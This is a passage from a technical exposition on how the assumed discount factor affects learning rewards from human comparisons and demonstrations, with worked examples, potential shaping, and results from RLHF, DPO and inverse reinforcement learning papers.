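| 0.9 | (0.090, 0.410) | c ≤ 0.22 |
| 0.99 | (0.451, 0.049) | c ≤ 9.2 |

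At γ = 0.99, choosing B reveals little about the weight on effort, since the penalty for a step of effort could be nine times the reward for a step of output. At γ = 0.9, the penalty must be small. At γ = 0.8, B has less discounted output than A, so a person who values output would choose B only if they also liked effort.

The boundary turns by 98 degrees between γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99. If both weights can have either sign, about 55% of the possible directions of w lie in exactly one of the two half-planes. The choice rules out exactly half of all directions at any γ, so a learner can't detect a wrong γ from the fraction ruled out.

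Every half-space of this kind contains w = 0, the reward that is consistent with any behaviour. Multiplying w by a positive number also doesn't change whether the inequality holds. Fixing the weight on output at 1 therefore sets the scale and assumes that output is desirable.

More comparisons narrow the range. Suppose the same person would stay with A if the machine took six days to build instead of five. The two answers imply that c is between 0.07 and 0.22 at γ = 0.9, between 7.5 and 9.2 at γ = 0.99, and between −0.32 and −0.26 at γ = 0.8. These ranges do not overlap, yet the answers are consistent with all three discount factors. Further questions about slightly longer or shorter projects could make a learner more certain of c without showing which γ is right.

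Other questions can expose a wrong assumption. If someone prefers one unit of output in ten steps to half a unit now, a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 counts the later unit as 0.35 and infers that the weight on output is zero or negative. If the same person also prefers some output to none, only a weight of exactly zero satisfies both inequalities, which suggests something in the model is wrong.

### The weights that explain a whole policy

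A demonstrated policy contains many implicit choices. To be optimal, it must be at least as good as every other policy, but there is no need for a separate inequality for each of them. A policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. In terms of the policy's successor features ψ, the condition is

w · (ψ(s, π(s)) − ψ(s, a)) ≥ 0

for every state s and action a. With n states and m actions, this gives n(m − 1) half-spaces, or 49,152 for a 128-by-128 grid with four actions. The weights that explain the policy are those that lie in all of them. In the running example, only the start state offers a choice, so there is a single inequality. Staying for one day before investing changes the counts by (1 − γ)(μ_A − μ_B), which leads to the same bound on c as before.

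Most of the inequalities in a large problem are redundant because others imply them. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to find a small set of demonstrations that teaches a learner as much about the reward as the whole policy would. They remove the redundant inequalities, then repeatedly pick the demonstration that accounts for the most inequalities still uncovered. This approximately solves the set cover problem, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible.

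*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) applies the same geometry to testing. The goal is a short "driver's test" that a person can give an agent to check whether its behaviour fits the person's values. If the agent's reward is linear in known features, the test can consist of choices between behaviours whose differences in feature counts define the boundary of the acceptable weights. An agent that makes every choice correctly has weights inside that boundary.

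Whether a question is redundant depends on γ. Suppose a tester can ask an agent to choose between B and A, and can also ask whether it would exert effort 1 now for output 1 at the next step, rather than do nothing. A yes to the second question implies c ≤ γ. At γ = 0.9, choosing B implies c ≤ 0.22, which is tighter than c ≤ 0.9, so the tester can drop the second question. At γ = 0.99, choosing B implies only c ≤ 9.2, which is looser than c ≤ 0.99, so the tester can drop the first.

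An agent with c = 5 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would choose B. A tester who assumes γ = 0.9 and asks only that question would conclude that c is at most 0.22. The tester would then expect the agent to accept one step of effort for one unit of output, but the agent would refuse.

### Noisy choices

People don't always choose the option they value more, particularly when the options are close. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in value into a probability:

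P(B over A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β w · (μ_B − μ_A)))

The parameter β describes how consistently the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the formula approaches the strict rule behind the half-space. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) uses this form for the partial-return model, with each reward multiplied by γ^t. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually in the form of comparisons.) An algorithm learns w by searching for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

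With an effort weight of −0.5 and β = 1, the model predicts that people choose B over A 7% of the time at γ = 0.8, 24% at 0.9 and almost always at 0.99. Much of this change comes from the scale of the counts, which grows with 1/(1 − γ). With normalised counts, the probabilities are 38%, 47% and 60%. A designer who raises γ without changing β therefore also assumes that people choose more consistently.

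How often people choose B tells us more than a single choice does. If people choose B 75% of the time, the value difference multiplied by β must equal log 3, about 1.1. With β = 1 and an output weight of 1, this gives c = −0.05 at γ = 0.9 and c = 8.98 at γ = 0.99. But doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether people care more or choose more consistently.

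Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* made this approach popular, add up the rewards in a segment without discounting. They note that this assumes the person doesn't care when things happen within the segment, and that it would also be reasonable to discount explicitly or to infer the person's own discount function. Most later work has kept the undiscounted sum. The segments are usually short, so a discount factor near 1 would change the sums little, but the weight a person gives to events after the segment can matter much more.

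### What happens after a segment ends

Suppose a person sees only the first L steps of A and B, where L is at least 5. Without discounting, A's segment is worth 0.5L and B's is worth L − 5 − 5c. If the person chooses B, then c ≤ L/10 − 1 under the partial-return model.

| Segment length | Implied cost of effort, no discounting |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | c ≤ 0 |
| 20 steps | c ≤ 1 |
| 50 steps | c ≤ 4 |
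| 100 steps | c ≤ 9 |

The length of the segment acts much like an effective horizon. If someone picks B from a ten-step clip because they expect the machine to keep running, the model treats the choice as evidence that effort is neutral or pleasant. Discounting within the segment makes this worse. With ten steps and γ = 0.9, the bound falls to −0.20.

Knox and colleagues made a related objection to the partial-return model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and proposed regret instead. Let V*(s) be the value of state s if the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q*(s, a) the value if it first takes action a. The regret of a segment is

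Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

and the model predicts that people tend to prefer the segment with less of it. Both values include everything that happens after the segment. In the running example at γ = 0.9, a choice of B therefore implies c ≤ 0.22 whatever the length of the segment, even if it lasts only one step.

Dandekar and colleagues multiply each term of the regret by γ^t. If outcomes are deterministic, the intermediate values then cancel, and the discounted regret of an L-step segment is

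V*(s₀) − [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(L−1)r_(L−1) + γ^L V*(s_L)].

The bracketed expression is the discounted partial return plus the discounted value of the state where the segment ends. If two segments start in the same state, the regret model differs from the partial-return model only by this end-state term. The cancellation requires the same γ in the values and the step weights.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the change in expected return, which is the negative of this expression without discounting, as a separate model. It matches regret in deterministic tasks but can differ when outcomes are random. In one example, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out at a random exit, and one of the exits carries a 50-point penalty. A driver who takes an unwise gamble and comes out close to the goal scores well on change in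 expected return, but the decision still counts as a mistake under regret.

Sparse rewards make the weakness of partial returns especially clear. If a robot receives reward only for completing a task, every segment that ends before completion has the same total reward, so the model rates them equally. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) plots reward and regret for 5,000 samples from a simulated bin-picking task. The reward arrived mainly at the end, while regret was spread more evenly over the steps and so could be used to distinguish early progress from early mistakes.

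### Which model fits people's choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models on people who compared short drives on a grid. They first taught participants the reward function, so they could calculate each drive's partial return and regret exactly. They then varied how they collected the comparisons to see whether people would follow a chosen model more closely. One experiment displayed each drive's partial return or regret, and another trained people to calculate it. A third trained people on one task and collected comparisons on another, and a fourth changed only the wording of the question. Each experiment had a control group without the change.

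The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicts correctly if people always choose the segment with the better score.

| Experiment | Partial return, control | Regret, control | Partial return, influenced | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | 48.6 | 55.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Training on another task | 60.0 | 72.9 | 86.3 | 72.6 |
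| Wording only | 54.8 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 68.7 |

Regret predicted the control group's choices better than partial return did in all four experiments. But people could learn to judge by partial return, and that training carried over to a new task, while training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training tired people out, and those participants reported more difficulty concentrating. The training experiment had only ten people in each group.

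The tasks had no discounting, and participants knew the score they were meant to maximise. The results therefore support the idea that people consider outcomes after a segment ends, but don't show whether people discount those outcomes.

The optimal values in the regret model depend on the reward, so an algorithm that learns the reward has to re-estimate them whenever the reward changes. The model also assumes that the person knows how to act optimally, which is doubtful in complicated tasks.

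Dandekar and colleagues question the assumption that the agent will act optimally after the segment. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An optimal driver should take the cliff road, but a trained agent that makes occasional mistakes may drive over the edge. They propose replacing the optimal policy with the policy the judge believes the agent will follow. In a human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their choices. In simulations, learning often worked better if judges did not assume an optimal agent.

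Cho and colleagues raise a similar concern about recorded data. If a poor policy produced a segment, a learner that evaluates the segment's actions as though an optimal policy would follow may attribute bad results to chance. They therefore label each segment with the policy that generated it and use that policy's value to calculate regret. This method requires information that many datasets lack.

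### A discounted segment with a value at the end

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a model that lies between partial return and regret. For a segment of L steps, the judge adds the discounted rewards of the first L − 1 steps to γ^(L−1) times an estimate of the value of the last state and action under the policy that produced the segment. The judge needs some idea of where the current behaviour is heading, but doesn't need to know the optimal policy.

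If the estimate is exact, adding it restores the expected discounted return of the whole trajectory, given what happened in the segment. A ten-step clip of the running example then gives the same bound on c as the full trajectories, provided that the policy would in fact continue as A or B does. Errors in the estimate matter less for longer segments, because their weight is γ^(L−1). But with a fixed number of steps to show the judge, longer segments mean fewer comparisons. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy in their segment problem is at most

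(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν,

where N is the total number of steps and ν is the largest error in the judge's estimate of the final value.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ν = 10, the bound is lowest at L = 1 if N is 10,000, and at about L = 290 if N is a million. With little data, accepting the judge's error is better than reducing the number of segments. The bound is a worst case, so these lengths are only a rough guide. In a test on a simulated running robot, with 4,000 training runs for each setting, the best length also increased with the number of steps available.

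Assmus and colleagues' algorithm, SP3O, updates the policy from these comparisons without learning a separate reward. In theory, it should sample a segment that starts t steps into a trajectory with probability proportional to γ^t. The expected update then points in the same direction as the gradient of the discounted return, provided the judge's final values are exact and the segments come from the current policy. For segments of 50 steps at γ = 0.99, the last segment of a 1,000-step trajectory would be about 14,000 times less likely to be sampled than the first. In the robot experiments, they sampled all start times with equal probability, partly because they scored policies by total undiscounted reward.

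They compared SP3O with three other methods that learn directly from comparisons of whole trajectories. On all three simulated robots, SP3O had the highest reward at the longest time horizon with at least one of the tested segment lengths. All the methods had the same limit on the number of steps shown to the judge, but the judge was a program that calculated the final value from what happened after the segment, and those later steps did not count towards the limit. Human judges would have to guess this value, and the experiments do not show how well they can.

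Assmus and colleagues also had to correct for the scale of discounted sums. They multiplied differences in return by 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and by 0.01 at γ = 0.999, so that a given difference in average reward produced roughly the same choice probability at both discount factors.

### Judging with one discount factor and training with another

Once an algorithm has learned a reward from comparisons, it usually trains a policy to maximise the discounted sum of that reward. The discount factor used for this training can differ from the one used to learn the reward. Suppose the true effort penalty is c = 0.5 and people compare 20-step segments of A and B without discounting. B is worth 12.5 and A is worth 10, so most people choose B. But A ranks above B at γ = 0.9, so a policy trained with that discount factor will never invest, even if the algorithm has learned the weights perfectly.

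Using slightly different discount factors to model preferences and to compute policies can be harmless. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use undiscounted sums in their preference models but apply γ = 0.999 when they compute and evaluate policies. A poorly learned reward can lead an agent to never end the task, and without discounting its true return would be minus infinity. With γ = 0.999, the return stays finite, and a reward 50 steps away still has 95% of its weight. They chose this value so that discounting would have a negligible effect on policies that perform well.

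A more serious problem is that comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. The constant adds the same amount to both sums, with or without discounting, but in a task that ends it can change which policy is best. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the task. Suppose the learned reward is 2 points too high on every move. Wandering then earns 1 point per step, and the last move to the goal earns 51. At γ = 0.9, wandering forever is worth only 10, so the vehicle still goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, it is worth 1,000, so the vehicle never finishes. The behaviour changes at γ ≈ 0.98, although the learned reward fits the comparisons equally well in both cases.

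Including segments that end early can solve this problem, because the constant then adds a different amount to each sum. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated segments at random, the partial-return model often failed to learn a useful reward, even from the preferences of people trained to follow that model. They then added 50 artificial comparisons in which one segment reached the goal in fewer than three steps and the other did not. With these comparisons, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often for every dataset and training set size they tested.

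The result is also more sensitive to γ when the segments differ in length. Suppose one segment has a reward of 0.5 at each of 25 steps, and another has 0.4 at each of 50 steps. Without discounting, the longer segment has the higher return, 20 to 12.5. At γ = 0.9, the shorter one has the higher return, 4.64 to 3.98, because steps after the 25th carry little weight. Both calculations count the shorter segment's missing 25 steps as zero reward. As with demonstrations, this is wrong if the recording simply stopped, and the comparison should then include an estimate of the shorter segment's remaining value.

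### Comparisons of language-model responses

In standard RLHF for language models, a person or another model compares two complete responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response a single score. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, implementations usually set γ = 1. The score applies to the whole response, so they treat all its tokens as parts of one action. If γ were 0.99 per token and the score arrived at the end of a 500-token response, it would be discounted to less than 1% of its value at the first token. The language model would also have a reason to finish sooner, an effect Ayoub and colleagues used to shorten reasoning.

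Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a derivation of the usual training method from the partial-return model that sets γ = 0. This is consistent with Lambert because the steps are different. All tokens within a response count equally, but the method gives no weight to anything that happens after the response. A clarifying question that leads to a much better answer in the next turn gets credit only if the judge anticipates that benefit. Lambert notes that conversations with several turns can instead be treated as a longer-horizon problem, where the discount factor between turns becomes a real choice.

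Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Each token's implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a fixed reference model. DPO adds these rewards over each response with equal weights and puts the difference between the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead multiply the implicit reward of token t by γ^t, a method they call D²PO.

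They discounted later tokens because they expected more benefit from improving the early ones. They had found that ordinary DPO changes a model's predictions most at the beginning of a response, and that models are already more confident about later tokens, because the earlier text makes them easier to predict. In Dewanto and Gallagher's terms, this discount factor is artificial, meaning that it helps training but isn't meant to represent how much a reader cares about the end of an answer.

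Shao and colleagues trained three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst as a training pair. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with a baseline's. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below correct for GPT-4-Turbo's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, D²PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, D²PO |
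|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 66.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 53.3% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 62.3% |

Four human evaluators also compared 200 pairs of Gemma 2 answers from each benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, they preferred D²PO in 116 cases and DPO in 48. On Arena-Hard, they preferred D²PO in 107 cases and DPO in 31. The rest were ties.

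Of the values tested, γ = 0.98 worked best. Nearly all values below 1 did better than DPO (γ = 1). Values slightly above 1 did worse on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. At γ = 0.98, the effective horizon is 50 tokens, and the first 200 tokens of a long response carry about 98% of the weight.

With equal weights, a 600-token response contributes twice as many terms to the sum as a 300-token one, so a model can learn to write longer answers if the preferred responses in its training data tend to be longer. At γ = 0.98, the total weights are almost equal, 50.0 for the longer response and 49.9 for the shorter, which probably explains part of the improvement in length. Shao and colleagues found that discounting reduced the imbalance between pairs in which the preferred response was longer and pairs in which it was shorter.

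The results do not show that weights have to fall exponentially. For Gemma 2, power-law weights, which fall more slowly for late tokens, scored 71.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 66.4% for γ^t, but they produced longer answers and scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2. Counting just the first part of each response, or reducing the weights linearly to zero, was only slightly better than DPO.

Shao and colleagues also give an upper bound on the loss from training with γ below 1 when the aim is undiscounted reward. One term of the bound falls as γ rises and another grows. For a 500-token response at γ = 0.98, the first term alone is 90% of the largest possible loss, so the bound barely limits the loss on long responses.

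This weighting is likely to do the most harm when the important difference comes late. If two solutions to a maths problem are identical for 300 tokens and then reach different answers, the first token that differs has a weight of 0.2% at γ = 0.98, and the comparison has almost no effect on training. On GSM8K, Llama 3 scored 78.5% before preference training, 70.5% after DPO and 72.0% after D²PO. Gemma 2 improved slightly, from 87.4% to 88.5% with DPO and 88.9% with D²PO. These averages show no general harm relative to DPO, but they do not isolate the effect of pairs of responses that differ only near the end.

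## Learning a reward when the discount factor is wrong or unknown

In the running example, the effort costs that can explain a choice of B depend on the assumed discount factor. A small error in γ may cause only a small error in the learned reward if the reward depends on a few features, but it can cause a large one if the reward can vary freely from state to state. This is because of potential shaping, a change to the reward that has no effect on behaviour at one discount factor but can dominate it at another.

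### Potential shaping

Let Φ assign a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s'. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The returns of all trajectories from the same start state therefore change by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

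The terms cancel only if the shaping and the sum use the same discount factor. For a reward shaped at γ₁ and used at γ₂, the addition splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The part in brackets does not change which policies are optimal at γ₂. The remaining term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'), is a real reward or penalty for reaching states with high potential.

In the running example, suppose only output matters, and give the productive state a potential of 20 and every other state a potential of 0. With shaping at γ = 0.9, entering the productive state earns 18, and each step there earns 1 + 18 − 20 = −1. Shaping leaves the values at γ = 0.9 unchanged, at 5 for A and 5.90 for B. At γ = 0.91, A is worth 5.56, but B is worth only 5.41 instead of 6.93, so the shaped reward ranks A first although B is better under the true reward.

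A smaller difference in γ can have the same effect if the potential is larger. The potential has to exceed about 18 to reverse this ranking at γ₂ = 0.91, 142 at 0.901 and 1,384 at 0.9001. Limiting the size of the rewards does not prevent this, because dividing the whole shaped reward by a large number leaves its rankings unchanged.

### How a wrong discount factor can fit perfectly

A learner that assumes the wrong γ may see no sign of the mistake. Let γ* be the demonstrator's discount factor and V* the value function of their optimal policy. The value of taking action a in state s is

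Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ*V*(s')] = E[(R + (γ* − γ)V*(s')) + γV*(s')].

The right-hand side expresses the same value for an agent with discount factor γ and reward R + (γ* − γ)V*(s'). This agent values each action as the demonstrator does, so it behaves identically. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction for demonstrators who choose partly at random.

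The extra term is what remains from potential shaping, with V* as the potential. If the assumed γ is too low, this term gives reward for things the demonstrator does only as a means to something else. For example, a person with γ* = 0.99 who cares only about output invests at once. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can reproduce this person's values exactly with a reward of 10 per step in the productive state, 9.06 for staying in the start state and between 8.6 and 9.0 for each step of effort. The person gets nothing from the effort itself, but the learned reward for it is almost as high as the reward for production. If the machine later stopped working, the learned reward would still favour building it.

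### How large the error can be

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the general problem under three common models of a demonstrator. In the first, the demonstrator always acts optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). The third is the maximum causal entropy model.

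If the second or third model is correct, and the discount factor is too, then with unlimited data the remaining candidate rewards differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. These rewards all rank policies the same way. Optimal behaviour gives less information about the reward, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

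These guarantees hold only at the discount factor used for learning. Suppose a learner correctly assumes the demonstrator's γ, and a designer then trains a policy at another value, perhaps for stability or because data are scarce. Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever the true reward, some rewards that fit the behaviour have different optimal policies at the new γ. This holds for all three models and any difference in γ. The only condition on the environment is that the agent's actions affect where it goes next in at least one state.

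They measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, using a distance between rewards that they compute in three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping and any movement of reward between next states, by replacing each reward with the smallest equivalent one.
2. Divide each result by its Euclidean length, so that scale does not matter.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

Two rewards rank all policies identically at distance 0 and in opposite orders at distance 1. If the angle between them after the second step is θ, their distance is sin(θ/2). A distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle corresponds to a distance of about 0.71. Skalse and Abate somewhat loosely describe rewards at distance 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

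The distance also bounds how much true reward an agent can lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as high as its current one under the learned reward. This loss, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switch, the loss is also at least another constant times the distance, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

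In the running example, the agent has a real choice only in the start state, so the distance is either 0 or 1, apart from ties. The shaped reward with a potential of 20 has distance 0 from the true reward at γ = 0.9 and distance 1 at γ = 0.91. An agent that followed this shaped reward at γ = 0.91 would lose 1.38 of a possible value of 6.93, or about 20%.

A learner that assumes the wrong γ cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 on this scale, however small the mistake and whichever discount factor is used to evaluate the result. If two demonstrators behave identically, the learner must return the same answer for both. If their rewards are at distance 1 from each other, that answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. Such pairs of demonstrators exist whenever the evaluation uses a different γ from theirs. If the evaluation uses the demonstrators' γ, the ambiguity comes from the learner's assumption,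 because rewards that fit equally well at the assumed γ can disagree completely at the true one.

Skalse and Abate call the result surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy. They conclude that researchers should be cautious about using reward learning to find out what people want, and suggest combining it with other sources of data.

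### What a small set of features changes

The theorems show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but not that an algorithm will choose it. They also require a set of candidate rewards large enough to include the shaping term. Skalse and Abate discuss smaller sets. If every candidate rewards only a single transition, for example, no two differ by potential shaping, so the theorems do not apply.

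This helps only if the true reward belongs to the smaller set and the algorithm searches only within that set. Even if we know something about the true reward, an unrestricted algorithm can still return a shaped version of it. The restriction also doesn't guarantee exact recovery. For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate show that the learned reward ranks all policies the same way as the true reward only if the mistake has the same effect as a change in β.

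A linear reward with few features is a restriction of this kind, but having few features does not always rule out shaping. In the running example at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for output and −0.22 for effort makes A and B equally good, so all policies are equally good. Adding any multiple of this reward to the true one therefore does not change how policies rank at γ = 0.9, just as with potential shaping. At γ = 0.89, however, the added reward favours A. Two features are enough to cause this problem here because the example contains only one decision.

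A second decision can remove the shaping direction. One example is the earlier choice between doing nothing and a one-step job (effort 1 now for output 1 at the next step). At γ = 0.9, these options tie when the penalty per unit of effort is 0.9, while A and B tie when it is 0.22. Only zero weights make both pairs of options tie, so no shaping direction remains.

To calculate the remaining error in a simple case, let the true discount factor be 0.9, the weight on output 1 and the weight on effort −0.2. With β = 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, the person chooses B over A 52.1% of the time and the one-step job over doing nothing 66.8% of the time. Given these two exact frequencies, a learner can solve for both weights at any assumed discount factor γ.

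| Assumed γ | Weight on output | Weight on effort | Cost of effort relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.901 | 1.01 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.91 | 1.17 | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.94 | 11.16 | −9.79 | 0.88 |

A small error in γ now causes only a small error in the reward, unlike in the worst case. But the error grows quickly, because near γ = 0.942 the two questions tie at the same effort penalty and stop giving separate information. A small feature set therefore helps only if the observed decisions depend on the features in different enough ways.

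A third question can also make γ measurable. Suppose the same person chooses between output 0.5 now and output 1 at the next step. With the true weights and discount factor, they choose to wait 59.9% of the time. The weights fitted at γ = 0.91 predict 61.8%, so they don't match this third frequency. In this example, 0.9 is the only discount factor between 0 and 1 that fits all three frequencies. But a difference of 1.9 percentage points is hard to detect. Even with the first two frequencies known exactly, it would take roughly 2,600 answers to the third question for the difference to reach two standard errors.

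Many algorithms penalise complicated rewards, which may help in a similar way. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm prefers simple rewards, a guarantee that holds among simple rewards also holds with high probability overall. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduces them.

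### Two demonstrators with known discount factors

When two demonstrators share a reward, differences in their discount factors can help identify it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for entropy-regularised policies, the kind that maximum causal entropy IRL assumes. According to Yao and colleagues' account of the result, two such policies with different, known discount factors identify the shared reward up to an added constant if the transition probabilities satisfy a rank condition.

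Potential shaping explains why. A change to the reward is invisible in the first demonstrator's behaviour only if it is potential shaping at γ₁, and invisible in the second's only if it is potential shaping at γ₂. To escape both, it must satisfy

γ₁E[Φ₁(s')] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂E[Φ₂(s')] − Φ₂(s)

for every state and action, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are two potentials. With h = γ₁Φ₁ − γ₂Φ₂, this becomes

E[h(s')] = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s).

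The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of h at the next state must be the same for every action. If the actions lead to sufficiently different places, this is possible only when h equals some constant k in every state. That is the role of the rank condition. Then Φ₁ − Φ₂ also equals k, and solving the two equations gives

Φ₁ = k(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂).

This is the same number in every state, so the change only adds a constant to the reward. As with the vehicle that never finishes, the constant matters only in a task that can end early.

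Dividing by γ₁ − γ₂ can amplify errors, so demonstrators with similar discount factors probably help little in practice. If the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91, a small error in h can become about 100 times as large in Φ₁. The condition on actions also rules out some simple problems, including the running example, where only the start state offers a choice.

The method requires knowing how often the demonstrators choose each action. An optimal demonstrator's choices show only which action is best, so they give inequalities instead of equations.

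### Several experts with unknown discount factors

In most applications, the experts' discount factors are unknown. Giwa and Lee (2021) propose estimating the discount factor together with the reward. Yao and colleagues consider several experts who share a reward but plan over different, unknown horizons. Their examples are doctors who differ in how aggressively they take patients off ventilators, and users of a health app who choose goals for less than one year, one to two years, or longer.

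Their first algorithm extends Ng and Russell's method, a linear programme that maximises the margin between the expert's action and the next-best one and penalises large rewards. Simply adding these margins over all experts can assign the same discount factor to several of them. Since the experts share a reward, this would leave the differences in their behaviour unexplained.

Yao and colleagues avoid this with an additional linear programme. For a given set of discount factors, it finds the largest set of states and actions for which a single reward can make the expert's choice strictly better. The main programme then maximises the smallest margin among those cases, while keeping every expert's policy optimal. An outer search looks for the discount factors that give the best result.

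The second algorithm extends maximum causal entropy IRL by matching each expert's feature counts at that expert's own discount factor, with the same reward weights for all experts. Algorithms usually solve the single-expert version by maximising the discounted likelihood of the demonstrations, but this fails when γ is unknown. The log-likelihood at step t is zero or negative and has weight γ^t, so lowering γ can improve the total by giving less weight to later actions. Yao and colleagues prove that parameters that reproduce all the experts perfectly may not even be a stationary point of this objective. Their algorithm therefore searches over discount factors separately and checks whether each set of discount factors allows an exact match.

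Whether a match exists depends on a system of K|A||S| linear equations, where K is the number of experts, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The system has (K + 1)|S| unknowns, made up of |S| rewards shared by all the experts and |S| values for each expert. Each additional expert adds |A||S| equations but only |S| unknowns. If the discount factors are wrong, the system may have no solution, or it may give a wrong reward that is unique up to a constant.

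Yao and colleagues tested this on three small problems, in which experts trade off the size of a reward against the probability of getting it, choose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away, or weigh a large reward against the risk of falling off a cliff. For three experts, the researchers tried every combination of discount factors between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, about a million in all. In each problem, a single reward could reproduce all three experts' policies only when the discount factors were the true ones.

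In the first problem, every combination of discount factors fitted the two experts perfectly. Each combination determined the reward up to a constant, but about 40% of these rewards generalised badly, with errors above 0.5 on new tasks. A perfect fit to two experts was therefore no evidence that the discount factors were right.

The three-expert result depends on knowing the experts' policies exactly. With estimated policies, an algorithm has to accept approximate matches, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the set of acceptable answers. Adding experts also does not always help. In the running example, each new expert adds one choice frequency but also one unknown discount factor, so no number of experts would be enough. Several different decisions by the same expert can be more informative than one decision by many experts.

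Trying a million combinations is impractical if each one requires a full optimisation. Yao and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new combination using a statistical model of the results so far. In the first problem, the linear-programming version reached the best value from the grid search within 100 iterations, and the entropy version converged within 50.

They then tested the learned rewards on new tasks. The table gives the average generalisation error and its standard deviation.

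| Problem | Linear-programming version | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|
| Size against probability | 0.009 ± 0.040 | 0.21 ± 0.25 |
| Small and near, or large and far | 0.039 ± 0.117 | 0.040 ± 0.065 |
| Cliff | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Most errors were small. The exception was the entropy version on the first problem, where it learned the wrong reward for one state.

The learned discount factors were less accurate than the rewards. In the first problem, the linear-programming version estimated them at about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. Such errors are expected when behaviour is optimal, because the same policy is usually optimal over a range of discount factors. In the running example with free effort, an expert who invests reveals only that their γ is at least 0.871. The estimates can therefore show which doctor plans further ahead, but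 not necessarily how much further.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe decisions such as when to replace a machine or when to retire. In these models, a person maximises discounted utility, which includes a random part that the researcher cannot observe. Under the most common assumption about the random part, the choice probabilities have the same form, exp(Q − V), as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Utility corresponds to the reward, so potential shaping causes the same ambiguity.

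In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar show that choices identify utilities only after the researcher has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the random part of utility, and the utility of a reference action. Identifying the discount factor as well requires a further assumption, such as the exclusion restriction that some variable affects what a person can expect in the future but has no direct effect in the present. If people behave differently when that variable changes, the difference must come from how they weigh the future.

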